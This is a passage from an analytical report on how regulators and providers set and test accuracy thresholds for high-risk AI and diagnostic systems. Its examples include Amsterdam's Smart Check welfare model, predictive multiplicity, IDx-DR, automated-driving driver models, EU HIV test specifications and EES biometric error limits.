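In this example, which also uses invented numbers, two groups each have 1,000 benefit applicants. Serious errors appear in 20% of applications from group A and 5% of those from group B. The tool has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate in both groups.

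| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |

A flagged applicant in group B is much more likely to have done nothing wrong than a flagged applicant in group A. To raise precision to 67% in group B without losing sensitivity, the tool could wrongly flag no more than 20 of the 950 correct applications, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. But then people in group A with correct applications would be almost five times as likely to face an investigation as those in group B.

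A specification that only requires "equal accuracy across groups" lets the provider choose which measure of accuracy should be equal. An honest applicant would probably care most about the false-alarm rate, while an investigator deciding how seriously to take a flag needs to know the precision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this choice when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its own data. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

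The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
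| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Both can be true because the share of applications labelled as meriting investigation differed between the groups, at 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. The city admitted that these labels were subjective.

The city decided to equalise the Dutch and non-Dutch figures in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure understates the difference for people with nothing to investigate. The non-Dutch figure is 29% higher than the Dutch one in the second row, but 70% higher in the third.

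To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other applicants, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, but the two groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were wrong.

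When prevalence differs between groups, the gaps between them can't all be zero, but a tool that treats one group badly on several measures can improve on all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another is therefore too strong.

Before the results of the live pilot were known, the city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also wrote that the model was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

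In the 2023 pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the project that November.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap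 at least that large about 15% of the time.

The city had also found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so the pilot model may have been no more biased than the process it was meant to replace. Having caseworkers screen the same applications would have been the best way to find out. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them and that the city could no longer make the comparison. After the pilot, the city returned to having caseworkers screen applications.

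Smart Check also had a problem with full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked. They were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality widened that gap.

### When equally accurate models disagree about one person

Accuracy figures for a group don't show whether an equally accurate model would have treated an individual differently. Suppose a company's screening model rejects a job applicant. If the provider had trained the model on a slightly different sample of past applications, it might have been just as accurate overall but accepted her. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

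Two models with the same statistical accuracy can disagree about many people. If each classifies 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, each makes 100 errors. They agree about everyone if they make the same errors, but disagree about 200 people if none of their errors overlap, and their statistical accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring this disagreement and giving deployers the results. A provider would train many models, varying both the data and the settings, and keep those whose accuracy is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best one. Each person then gets a conflict ratio:

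conflict ratio = min(models that answer yes, models that answer no) / number of models

If 150 of 200 models reject an applicant and 50 accept her, her conflict ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means they are evenly split. For a whole dataset, the researchers use "δ-ambiguity", the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level, δ.

The result depends heavily on how the provider produces the models. In one experiment, the researchers created artificial data in which half of the cases had outcomes decided by coin toss, with a true conflict ratio of 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data and varied only the settings, the models behaved so similarly that much of the conflict did not show up. Training 200 models, each on its own random sample of the data, gave a ratio much closer to 0.5. The researchers found a similar pattern when they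 used US survey data to predict whether people had a job. A provider that retrained its model only on identical data could therefore report a figure that is too low.

The margin also matters. In the employment experiment, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers kept any model within ten percentage points of it. Some of the conflict may therefore have been between better and worse models, which is a weaker reason to call a decision arbitrary than conflict between similarly accurate ones. A specification that used conflict ratios would have to fix the margin ε, the type of model and the way of varying the data.

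The legal case for the proposal depends on the phrase "specific persons" in Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV. Frohnapfel and colleagues read it as including individuals, and suggest that providers give deployers a tool for calculating anyone's conflict ratio. They acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the individuals, and that their proposal goes beyond deployers' current obligations. The phrase could instead mean particular kinds of people, since it is hard to say what "degrees of accuracy" would mean for a person when the system makes only one prediction about them.

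The proposal has a practical advantage even if that reading is wrong. Calculating a conflict ratio doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an employer could calculate one for a new applicant before making a decision. If the ratio were high, a recruiter could review the application without relying on the model. But a low ratio doesn't show that the decision is right. If all 200 models learned from the same prejudiced hiring decisions, they may all reject the same good applicant.

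### What a specification can require

A specification can prevent some of these problems by describing the conditions of use in more detail. For a sepsis tool, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Before staff see any alerts, the tool must run silently at the hospital for six months. It must flag at least 50% of adult patients who develop sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, before staff order tests or treatment for it. These patients include those who develop it in their first hour. At least 20% of the patients the tool flags must develop sepsis. The hospital must repeat the test after any change to the model or its threshold.

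The silent run tests the tool on the hospital's own patients without letting its alerts influence the results. The timing rule ensures that the tool gets no credit for repeating what doctors already suspect, and the first-hour rule stops the provider from leaving out difficult cases.

Wong and colleagues also recommend local testing before use, but it is expensive, and a small hospital may see too few cases for a useful result. Local tuning adds another difficulty because each hospital then uses a slightly different model. The provider of such a product could declare the range of results across its test sites, such as an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and describe each site.

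The AI Act already provides some means of checking performance after the sale. Providers must have a monitoring plan, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that deployers must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. A provider could therefore use the instructions to specify the local test and the results that should trigger a new one.

Setting those limits involves the same trade-off as setting the size of a test. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients every quarter, and the tool normally finds 60% of them. If the hospital retests whenever the tool finds fewer than 50, chance will cause a needless retest in about 2% of quarters. If the tool's true sensitivity drops to 50%, the hospital has a 46% chance of noticing in any one quarter and a chance of just over 90% of noticing within a year. The hospital could also track the share of patients the tool flags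 each day, without waiting for diagnoses. A sudden change in that share would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show whether the patients or the tool had changed.

Annex IV requires providers to describe planned changes and their effect on performance, and to include signed test reports for them. Providers must also record relevant changes over the system's lifecycle. A specification could allow a shorter retest for planned changes and require the full test for all others. Both tests should include some new cases, because a test set becomes less useful when it is reused.

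## Setting the level that counts as good enough

The sepsis specification requires a tool to flag at least 50% of cases, and the mole-triage specification requires 95%. Both figures are invented, and a regulator could not find out whether they are right by taking more care over the measure, the labels or the test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider the acceptance threshold the part of an accuracy evaluation that most obviously depends on value judgements.

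There are four main ways to set one:

| Method | Data needed | Hidden value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Match human experts | Results of the tool and the experts on the same cases | Which experts to match, and on which measure |
| Match the procedure being replaced | Error rates of present practice, including the people it never reaches | That today's errors are tolerable |
| Match the best available system | Tests of rival systems on the same cases | Which errors matter most, and what an improvement is worth |
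| Keep expected harm below a limit | Prevalence, error rates and the harm each error does | How much harm is tolerable, and to whom |

### Matching human experts

In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle, Fink and colleagues gave 100 magnified images of skin lesions to a neural network and to 58 dermatologists. The dermatologists worked first from the images alone and then with clinical information and more photographs. According to *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, their average sensitivity rose from 86.6% in the first round to 88.9% in the second, and their specificity from 71.3% to 75.7%. The network's specificity was significantly higher in both comparisons. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the network and an average of 0.79 for the dermatologists.

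The network beat most but not all of the dermatologists, so it passes if the threshold is the average dermatologist and fails if the threshold is the best one. The same review describes a study by Brinker and colleagues in which a network outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists. That network would fail if the threshold were the performance of any of the other 21.

The average score seems a fairer standard than the best score for a tool that many clinics will use, since few patients see the best of 58 dermatologists. The best score in a group is also partly luck. If all 58 have a true sensitivity of 87% and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them finds all 20 melanomas in a test is over 97%. In that case, a threshold based on the best score would be 100%, which none of the 58 could meet in the long run.

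Whether a tool counts as good enough can also depend on the measure. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a study by Ferris and colleagues in which a classifier had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 42.5%. Board-certified dermatologists had a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 65.4%, so the classifier was much better at finding melanomas but much worse at clearing harmless lesions. Physician assistants found 80.5% of melanomas, more than the dermatologists, but also raised more false alarms. Nobody can say which of these results a tool should match without first deciding how bad each kind of error is.

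### How much worse is still acceptable

A tool that is cheaper or faster than a dermatologist may be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate. In a non-inferiority test, the margin is how much less accurate the tool is allowed to be. The tester calculates a confidence interval for how much less accurate the tool is than the experts, and the tool passes if the whole interval is below the margin.

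Suppose dermatologists and a tool examine the same 500 melanomas, with these invented results:

| | Tool finds it | Tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dermatologists find it** | 410 | 30 |
| **Dermatologists miss it** | 25 | 35 |

The dermatologists find 440 melanomas (88%) and the tool finds 435 (87%), a difference of −1 percentage point. Only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference, and its standard error is

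√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement (30 and 25) and n is 500. This gives about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −3.9 to +1.9. With a margin of 5 points the tool passes, and with a margin of 3 it fails.

A margin of 5 points means accepting that the tool might miss up to five more of every 100 melanoma patients than the dermatologists would. Providers have a financial reason to prefer a wide margin, because the test then needs fewer melanomas. If the tool is truly as good as the dermatologists, and the tool and the dermatologists disagree on 11% of melanomas, as here, a test needs about 345 melanomas to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 1,380 with a margin of 2.5 points.

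Margins can also add up. If each new tool has to be non-inferior only to the one before it, three generations with a margin of 5 percentage points could lower sensitivity from 88% to 73% even though each one passed. Comparing every new tool with the original standard prevents this.

### Matching the procedure being replaced

Present practice is often worse than a test of experts suggests, because some patients never see an expert. Diabetes can cause retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) notes that fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. It also cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a detailed reading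 of photographs would find.

If half of patients see an ophthalmologist, and ophthalmologists find 73% of the cases among them, the procedure finds about 37% of all cases. A tool with a sensitivity of only 60% would find more if family doctors used it on everyone. But patients who would have seen the ophthalmologist would be worse off, because their chance of detection would fall from 73% to 60%. The tool would still meet a threshold based on the overall result, because the extra cases found among other patients would outweigh this loss.

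### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. No doctor reviews the images, but the system only determines which patients to refer to an eye specialist and doesn't make a final diagnosis.

Ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them to provide the reference labels. The analysis covered 819 people, 198 of whom had more than mild disease.

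The researchers had fixed two levels in advance for each measure, a goal and a lower level that the trial had to rule out:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results beat their goals, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. But to succeed formally, the trial only had to rule out the lower levels. By an exact test, finding 161 of the 198 cases (81%) would have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding at least that many. The trial is therefore good evidence that the sensitivity of IDx-DR is above 75%, but it doesn't establish that it is above 85%. Its specificity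 is clearly above both its lower level and its goal.

The researchers also checked the worst case by assuming that the system had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a complete reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the goal, but the confidence interval was still entirely above 75%.

Abràmoff and colleagues give less support for their choice of goals than for the finding that the system met them. They write that the goals reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol, and that they had discussed the goals with the FDA. But expected enrolment does not determine how many missed cases are acceptable. They also call sensitivity a matter of patient safety, and note that a false alarm leads to a specialist's appointment, not unnecessary treatment. That explains why sensitivity should have the higher goal, but not why the goal was 85% instead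 of 80% or 90%.

Even so, fixing the goals in advance was valuable. An outside company locked the software and withheld the results from IDx, its maker, until the trial ended, so IDx could not adjust the system or lower the goals after seeing the results.

### Matching the best available system

IDx-DR soon had a competitor, EyeArt, whose maker reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% over 30,405 episodes in England's screening programme. If those figures are the state of the art, a system with a sensitivity that was respectable in 2018 now misses about three times as many cases as the best system.

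These figures don't show which system is better, though, because IDx-DR has the higher specificity and the two makers tested their systems on different patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* also cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. An almost identical version had earlier scored 97% on a laboratory dataset, so a regulator who took the best published figure as the state of the art could have failed IDx-DR for falling short of that earlier result. Setting a threshold based on the state of the art requires testing the rival systems on the same patients, which competitors have little reason to arrange.

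The AI Act refers only to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art and doesn't specify how far behind it a product may fall before its accuracy stops being appropriate. If the threshold rises quickly, clinics whose only alternative is no screening at all could lose cheap, adequate tools, but if it never rises, providers have no reason to improve.

In some fields, even the best available system may also be too inaccurate to use. COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend in about two-thirds of cases, and people with no legal training did about as well. A new tool could match that accuracy and still be a poor basis for keeping someone in jail.

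### Keeping harm below a limit

A regulator can avoid comparisons altogether by deciding how much harm to tolerate. Suppose a screening service accepts at most one missed melanoma per 1,000 people tested. If h is that limit (0.001) and π is the prevalence, then

minimum sensitivity = 1 − h / π

To miss no more than one melanoma per 1,000 people examined, the tool needs a sensitivity of 90% if 1% of them have melanoma. At a referral clinic where 30% of patients have it, the tool needs 99.7%, which no tool or dermatologist is likely to achieve. If fewer than one person in 1,000 has melanoma, a program that never flags anyone meets the limit. A full calculation would also include false alarms, weight each error by its consequences, and compare the resulting harm with what would happen without the tool.

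The EU has used this approach for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As originally adopted, it suggested a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data. Manufacturers could use another measure if they could justify it.

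It is difficult to prove that a vehicle meets the limit. Under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also describes such a target as difficult to prove for any given system in its own operating conditions.

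Accident data also set a low standard, because they include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A self-driving car that only matches the average drives less safely than a sober, attentive person.

### The competent and careful driver

UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets a stricter standard in Regulation 157, its 2021 rules for systems that take over driving within a motorway lane. The standard is a "competent and careful human driver", who is neither the average driver nor the best one. To make this testable, an annex to the regulation turns the driver into a simulation. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver goes through four steps:

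1. It notices the other car once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, provided that a collision is less than two seconds away.
4. It reaches full braking, 0.774 times the force of gravity, 0.6 seconds later.

If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. When a car cuts in travelling 40 km/h slower, the simulated driver gets about 13 metres closer before braking and another 11 metres closer while braking, so it needs a gap of about 24 metres. A crash is therefore preventable if the car cuts in 30 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 20 metres ahead. If the simulated driver reacted 0.3 seconds sooner, it would need only about 21 metres, and the system would also have to avoid crashes when cars cut in between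 21 and 24 metres ahead.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation doesn't explain where these values come from. They tested the simulated driver on 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car cut in and the human driver braked in time. They removed the human's braking from the recorded data and let the simulated driver respond instead. It generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38 cases.

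The annex also offers a second model, which brakes gently when it anticipates danger. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) found that anticipation makes many more crashes preventable, and proposed the model to raise the standard. In the near-crashes, the model braked much earlier than the humans did, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that it overreacts to small sideways movements. The regulation lets manufacturers take guidance from either model, although the first seems too lenient and the second too cautious.

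The test of the models is also biased, because it left out drivers who failed to avoid a crash. That probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only cut-ins on fairly straight roads.

In June 2026 UNECE adopted broader rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that they come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether to turn it into law. Both keep the competent and careful driver as the minimum but set no fixed performance figures. Manufacturers must instead submit a "safety case", a structured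 argument supported by simulations, track tests and road tests.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, lists some of the requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page summarises a proposed text for the accompanying guidance. The text calls the careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and authorities would not presume any one approach to be better.

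This avoids writing another doubtful driver model into law. However, one manufacturer's careful driver may need 24 metres and another's 21, and each authority will have to judge whether the manufacturer's case for its figure is convincing. The principle in the new regulations is more sensible than the older regulation's questionable threshold, but compliance is harder to check because two authorities could apply the principle differently.

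### The same tool in different roles

The right threshold also depends on what people do with a tool's output. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma tool should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that lower accuracy may be enough if it only supports family doctors or helps allocate appointments.

In this invented example, a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, while dermatologists have a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 75%. A service examines 10,000 people, 200 of whom have melanoma. The table assumes that the tool and the dermatologists make unrelated errors.

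| Role of the tool | Melanomas missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (dermatologists alone) | 24 | 2,450 |
| Replacement | 40 | 980 |
| Second reader (either can flag a mole) | 5 | 3,185 |
| Triage: dermatologists see only flagged patients | 59 | 245 |
| Triage: dermatologists see everyone, flagged patients first | 24 | 2,450 |

As a second reader, the tool prevents 19 missed melanomas even though it is worse than the dermatologists at finding them. In that role it hardly needs a minimum sensitivity, but it does need a minimum specificity, because every extra false alarm takes up an appointment or leads to a biopsy.

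A triage tool can need either the lowest sensitivity or the highest, depending on what it decides. If it only decides who goes first, its errors delay 40 melanoma patients without excluding them, and the threshold depends on how much the delay harms them. If it decides who sees a dermatologist at all, its misses add to the dermatologists' own. To keep the sensitivity of the whole service at 86% or more, the tool would need about 98% (0.86 / 0.88). A triage tool can therefore safely have a lower threshold only if someone still examines the patients it clears.

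In practice, a tool and a dermatologist will probably miss some of the same unusual melanomas. If so, a second reader helps less than the table suggests, and strict triage adds less harm.

### Whether to set uniform minimum levels

Under the AI Act, providers set their own thresholds, and a provider with a weak tool has a reason to set a low one. A common minimum would remove that incentive and protect patients in every member state equally. It would also give assessors a simple ground for rejecting a product. Perhaps most importantly, a public body would decide how many missed cases are tolerable and would have to defend that decision publicly.

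Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses are too varied and the value judgements too complex. The melanoma example supports this conclusion. Under a minimum sensitivity of 90%, the tool could not be used as a second reader, even though it would prevent 19 missed melanomas in that role. A tool with 91% sensitivity could still be used to decide who sees a dermatologist, which would add about 16 missed melanomas.

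This is a strong argument against one figure for all high-risk systems, or even for all melanoma tools. It is weaker against a figure for a single use when the specification also fixes the system's role, the patients and the reference labels. The FDA and the makers of IDx-DR agreed on figures for such a use before the trial began, and some existing laws contain figures for similarly narrow tasks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that some new uses have no existing procedure to compare them with. A regulator would have to estimate the harms of those uses directly and would have less evidence for any minimum.

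A narrow minimum can still become outdated or leave providers with no reason to exceed it. A regulator could set a date for reviewing it and require each provider to report how its tool compares with current practice on the same cases. The minimum would keep out the worst tools, and buyers could use the comparisons to choose among the rest.

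## Rules that already contain accuracy figures

EU rules set minimum accuracy figures for HIV tests and for the fingerprint and face checks at the EU's borders, and Chinese rules set them for chatbots and other generative AI services. Buyers can learn a good deal about a product from the HIV figures and somewhat less from the border figures. The Chinese figures mean little unless someone other than the provider writes the test questions.

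### HIV tests

If a blood bank's HIV test misses an infection, a patient may receive infected blood. The EU therefore puts these tests in class D, its highest risk class for laboratory tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets "common specifications" for them, which are detailed requirements that the European Commission can write itself, for instance where no harmonised standard exists. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. Manufacturers must follow the specifications for HIV tests or, according to the Commission's website, show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

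These are the main requirements for tests that look for antibodies to the virus:

| | Standard test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive specimens | 400 of HIV-1 and 100 of HIV-2 | 400 of HIV-1 and 100 of HIV-2 |
| Minimum sensitivity | Must find all of them | Must find all of them |
| Blood donors | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Minimum specificity among donors | 99.5% | 99% |
| Specimens likely to cause false alarms | 100 | 300, including 200 from pregnant women |

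A manufacturer can't meet these numbers with easy cases alone. The positive specimens must reflect different stages of infection, and at least three must come from each available subtype of HIV-1. For the standard test, the donations must be consecutive, come from at least two centres and include some from first-time donors.

If a test detects all 500 specimens, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 99.4% for that mix of specimens. Detecting all 100 HIV-2 specimens gives the same confidence only that sensitivity to HIV-2 is at least 97%. Requiring a perfect score is hard on manufacturers, since a test that misses one infection in 1,000 would fail 39% of the time.

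The specificity rule is more lenient. It allows 25 false positives among 5,000 donors and doesn't mention a confidence interval, so a standard test with a true specificity of 99.4% would pass about one time in five. Chance matters more for rapid tests because their sample is smaller. A test with a false-positive rate one and a half times the limit has about a 12% chance of passing as a rapid test and a 2% chance as a standard one.

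The reference labels come from state-of-the-art tests already on the EU market. If the new test's result differs from the label, the manufacturer has to resolve the discrepancy as far as possible, using further tests, a different marker of infection, the patient's diagnosis or a later blood sample. As in the eye-imaging studies that reviewed only disagreements, nobody looks for specimens that the old and new tests both got wrong. But the labels are still much better than a second opinion on the same photograph, because a different marker or a later sample provides new evidence.

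The requirement to detect every positive specimen is weaker for recent infections. For some weeks after infection, a person has the virus but few or no antibodies. The manufacturer must test at least 40 specimens from this early stage, but the new test only has to match the state of the art on them. The test must detect all specimens from a slightly later stage, which the Commission defines partly by existing antibody tests detecting them. A new test can therefore meet the 100% requirement without detecting infections any earlier than existing tests do.

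The specificity figure also depends on what happens after a positive result. Suppose that one donor in 10,000 has HIV (an invented figure). Among a million donations, a test with 99.5% specificity would find about 100 infections and give about 5,000 false positives. That is far too many for the test to be used alone for diagnosis, but it is only a first-line test. Laboratories can check positive results with a confirmatory test, for which the Commission sets different requirements. A confirmatory test may return "indeterminate" for an infected specimen but never "negative", and it must give no false positives among 200 donors.

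HIV tests for home use must meet the same requirements as tests for professional use. The manufacturer must also try them on at least 200 people who know they have HIV and 400 who don't know their status, and have at least 100 people interpret a range of results. The table for these trials gives the number of participants but no separate pass mark for their performance.

Manufacturers run these evaluations themselves, but an outside assessor, called a notified body, must certify the product before sale. Under the parent law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, an EU reference laboratory must also test the product's performance itself if one has been designated for that type of test. The notified body can't issue a certificate if the laboratory's opinion is unfavourable.

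Meeting these requirements is expensive. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the industry association MedTech Europe objected that some of the required specimens were very hard to obtain. The Commission kept the disputed requirements.

### Fingerprints and faces at the border

The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when people from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area for short stays. It stores their fingerprints and a facial image, and compares these with new ones when the travellers return. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets maximum error rates for these comparisons.

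In a "verification", the system checks whether a traveller is the person they claim to be. It gives the two images a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a decision threshold. The false match rate is the share of attempts by impostors that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of attempts by genuine travellers that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers one and raises the other, as in this invented example of a face-matching system:

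| Decision threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 70 | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 0.005% | 2.5% |

The Commission fixes the false match rate at 0.05%, or five in 10,000, and requires a false non-match rate below 1% for faces at that setting. The tester would set the threshold at 70, and the system would pass with a false non-match rate of 0.8%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.3% in the top row, but only at a threshold that accepts ten times as many impostors. Once one rate is fixed, two systems can be compared by the other alone, and neither rate depends on how common impostors are. The choice of 0.05% is still a value judgement about how many impostors to accept in return for fewer rejected travellers.

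The system can also search its whole database to find out whether a person is already in it, which the Commission calls "identification". The limits for these searches follow the same pattern:

| Task | Rate of wrong matches, fixed | Rate of missed matches, limited |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
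| Identification by fingerprint and face | 0.1% | Below 1% |

Identification is much harder, because every search gives the system many chances to be wrong. With ten million people in the database, a false match rate of 0.05% per comparison would produce about 5,000 wrong matches per search. If errors were independent, the rate per comparison would have to be about one in ten billion for a search to stay within the 0.1% limit. As the database grows, the system needs a stricter threshold and will tend to miss more people. The Commission's limits don't specify a database size, so a system that meets them in its first year could fail later even if the software doesn't change.

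The decision doesn't set a minimum sample size either. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, must measure the error rates at least monthly on a representative sample of real travellers. This requires little manual labelling. To measure false matches, the software compares a traveller's fingerprints or face with other people's records chosen at random, and counts any match as an error. To measure false non-matches, it uses travellers whose identity has been confirmed by other means, such as their documents.

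These labels are good but not perfect. The Commission calls the genuine comparisons "assumed" because an undetected impostor may be among them. The opposite problem arises when one person has registered under two names. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* (2026) reports that biometric checks in Romania exposed a traveller with two identities. If the monthly test had compared those two records, it would have counted the correct match as an error.

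Random comparisons may also make the face check look more secure than it is. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one from a sibling or another person who looks similar, and the system may wrongly accept more than five in 10,000 of these impostors.

The limits also leave out many people whom the system can't handle well. The EES stores poor-quality fingerprints but doesn't use them for identification, except for law enforcement. Suppose that 3% of travellers have such prints and the system misses 1.4% of the others. It would meet the 1.5% limit, but a fingerprint search would fail to find 4.4% of all travellers. The Commission's target for failed registrations is zero, but it sets no maximum. Children under 12 and people who physically can't give fingerprints are exempt. eu-LISA (2026) counted 978,940 such exemptions for the first quarter of 2026. The decision also sets no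 separate limits by age, sex or skin colour.

### What is known about the border system in use

The EES started on 12 October 2025 and was officially in full operation from 10 April 2026. The monthly measurements should show whether the system meets its limits, but eu-LISA's quarterly report doesn't include them. The report covers refusals of entry, fingerprint exemptions and changes to permitted stays. Error rates aren't on the list of quarterly statistics in the EES law.

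Even a small error rate would affect many people. Biometric Update's *France praises EES performance despite congestion across EU travel hubs* quotes the French interior ministry's count of more than 110 million crossings by July 2026. If each had included a face check with an error rate of 1%, the system would have wrongly rejected about 1.1 million genuine attempts. The public can't work out the true number without the measured error rates. It may be far lower, because the software may do much better than its limit and many crossings didn't include a full check.

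A border guard can look at the passport of a traveller the system falsely rejects, so the traveller isn't necessarily turned away. But if one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor and the system were just within its limit for faces, guards would see about 100 genuine travellers for every impostor.

Some of the system's problems arise before it compares anything. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that authorities have had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrive, so no biometrics are collected. *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that EU officials have informally allowed nine countries to postpone full biometric checks indefinitely. Travellers whose fingerprints aren't taken can't add to the false match rate, even if many of them get through on false passports.

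The checking is also not independent, because eu-LISA runs the system it measures. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief by eu-LISA and other EU bodies, acknowledges that the EU has no independent testing capability comparable to NIST's in the United States. The 2019 decision doesn't specify what should happen if the system misses a limit.

### China's pass rates for generative AI

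China's figures apply to a much broader task. GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and supports their registration process.

The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion and promoting ethnic hatred to discrimination and violating privacy. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of them. This figure is in the main text, while an appendix "for reference" describes how to test it and adds further pass rates:

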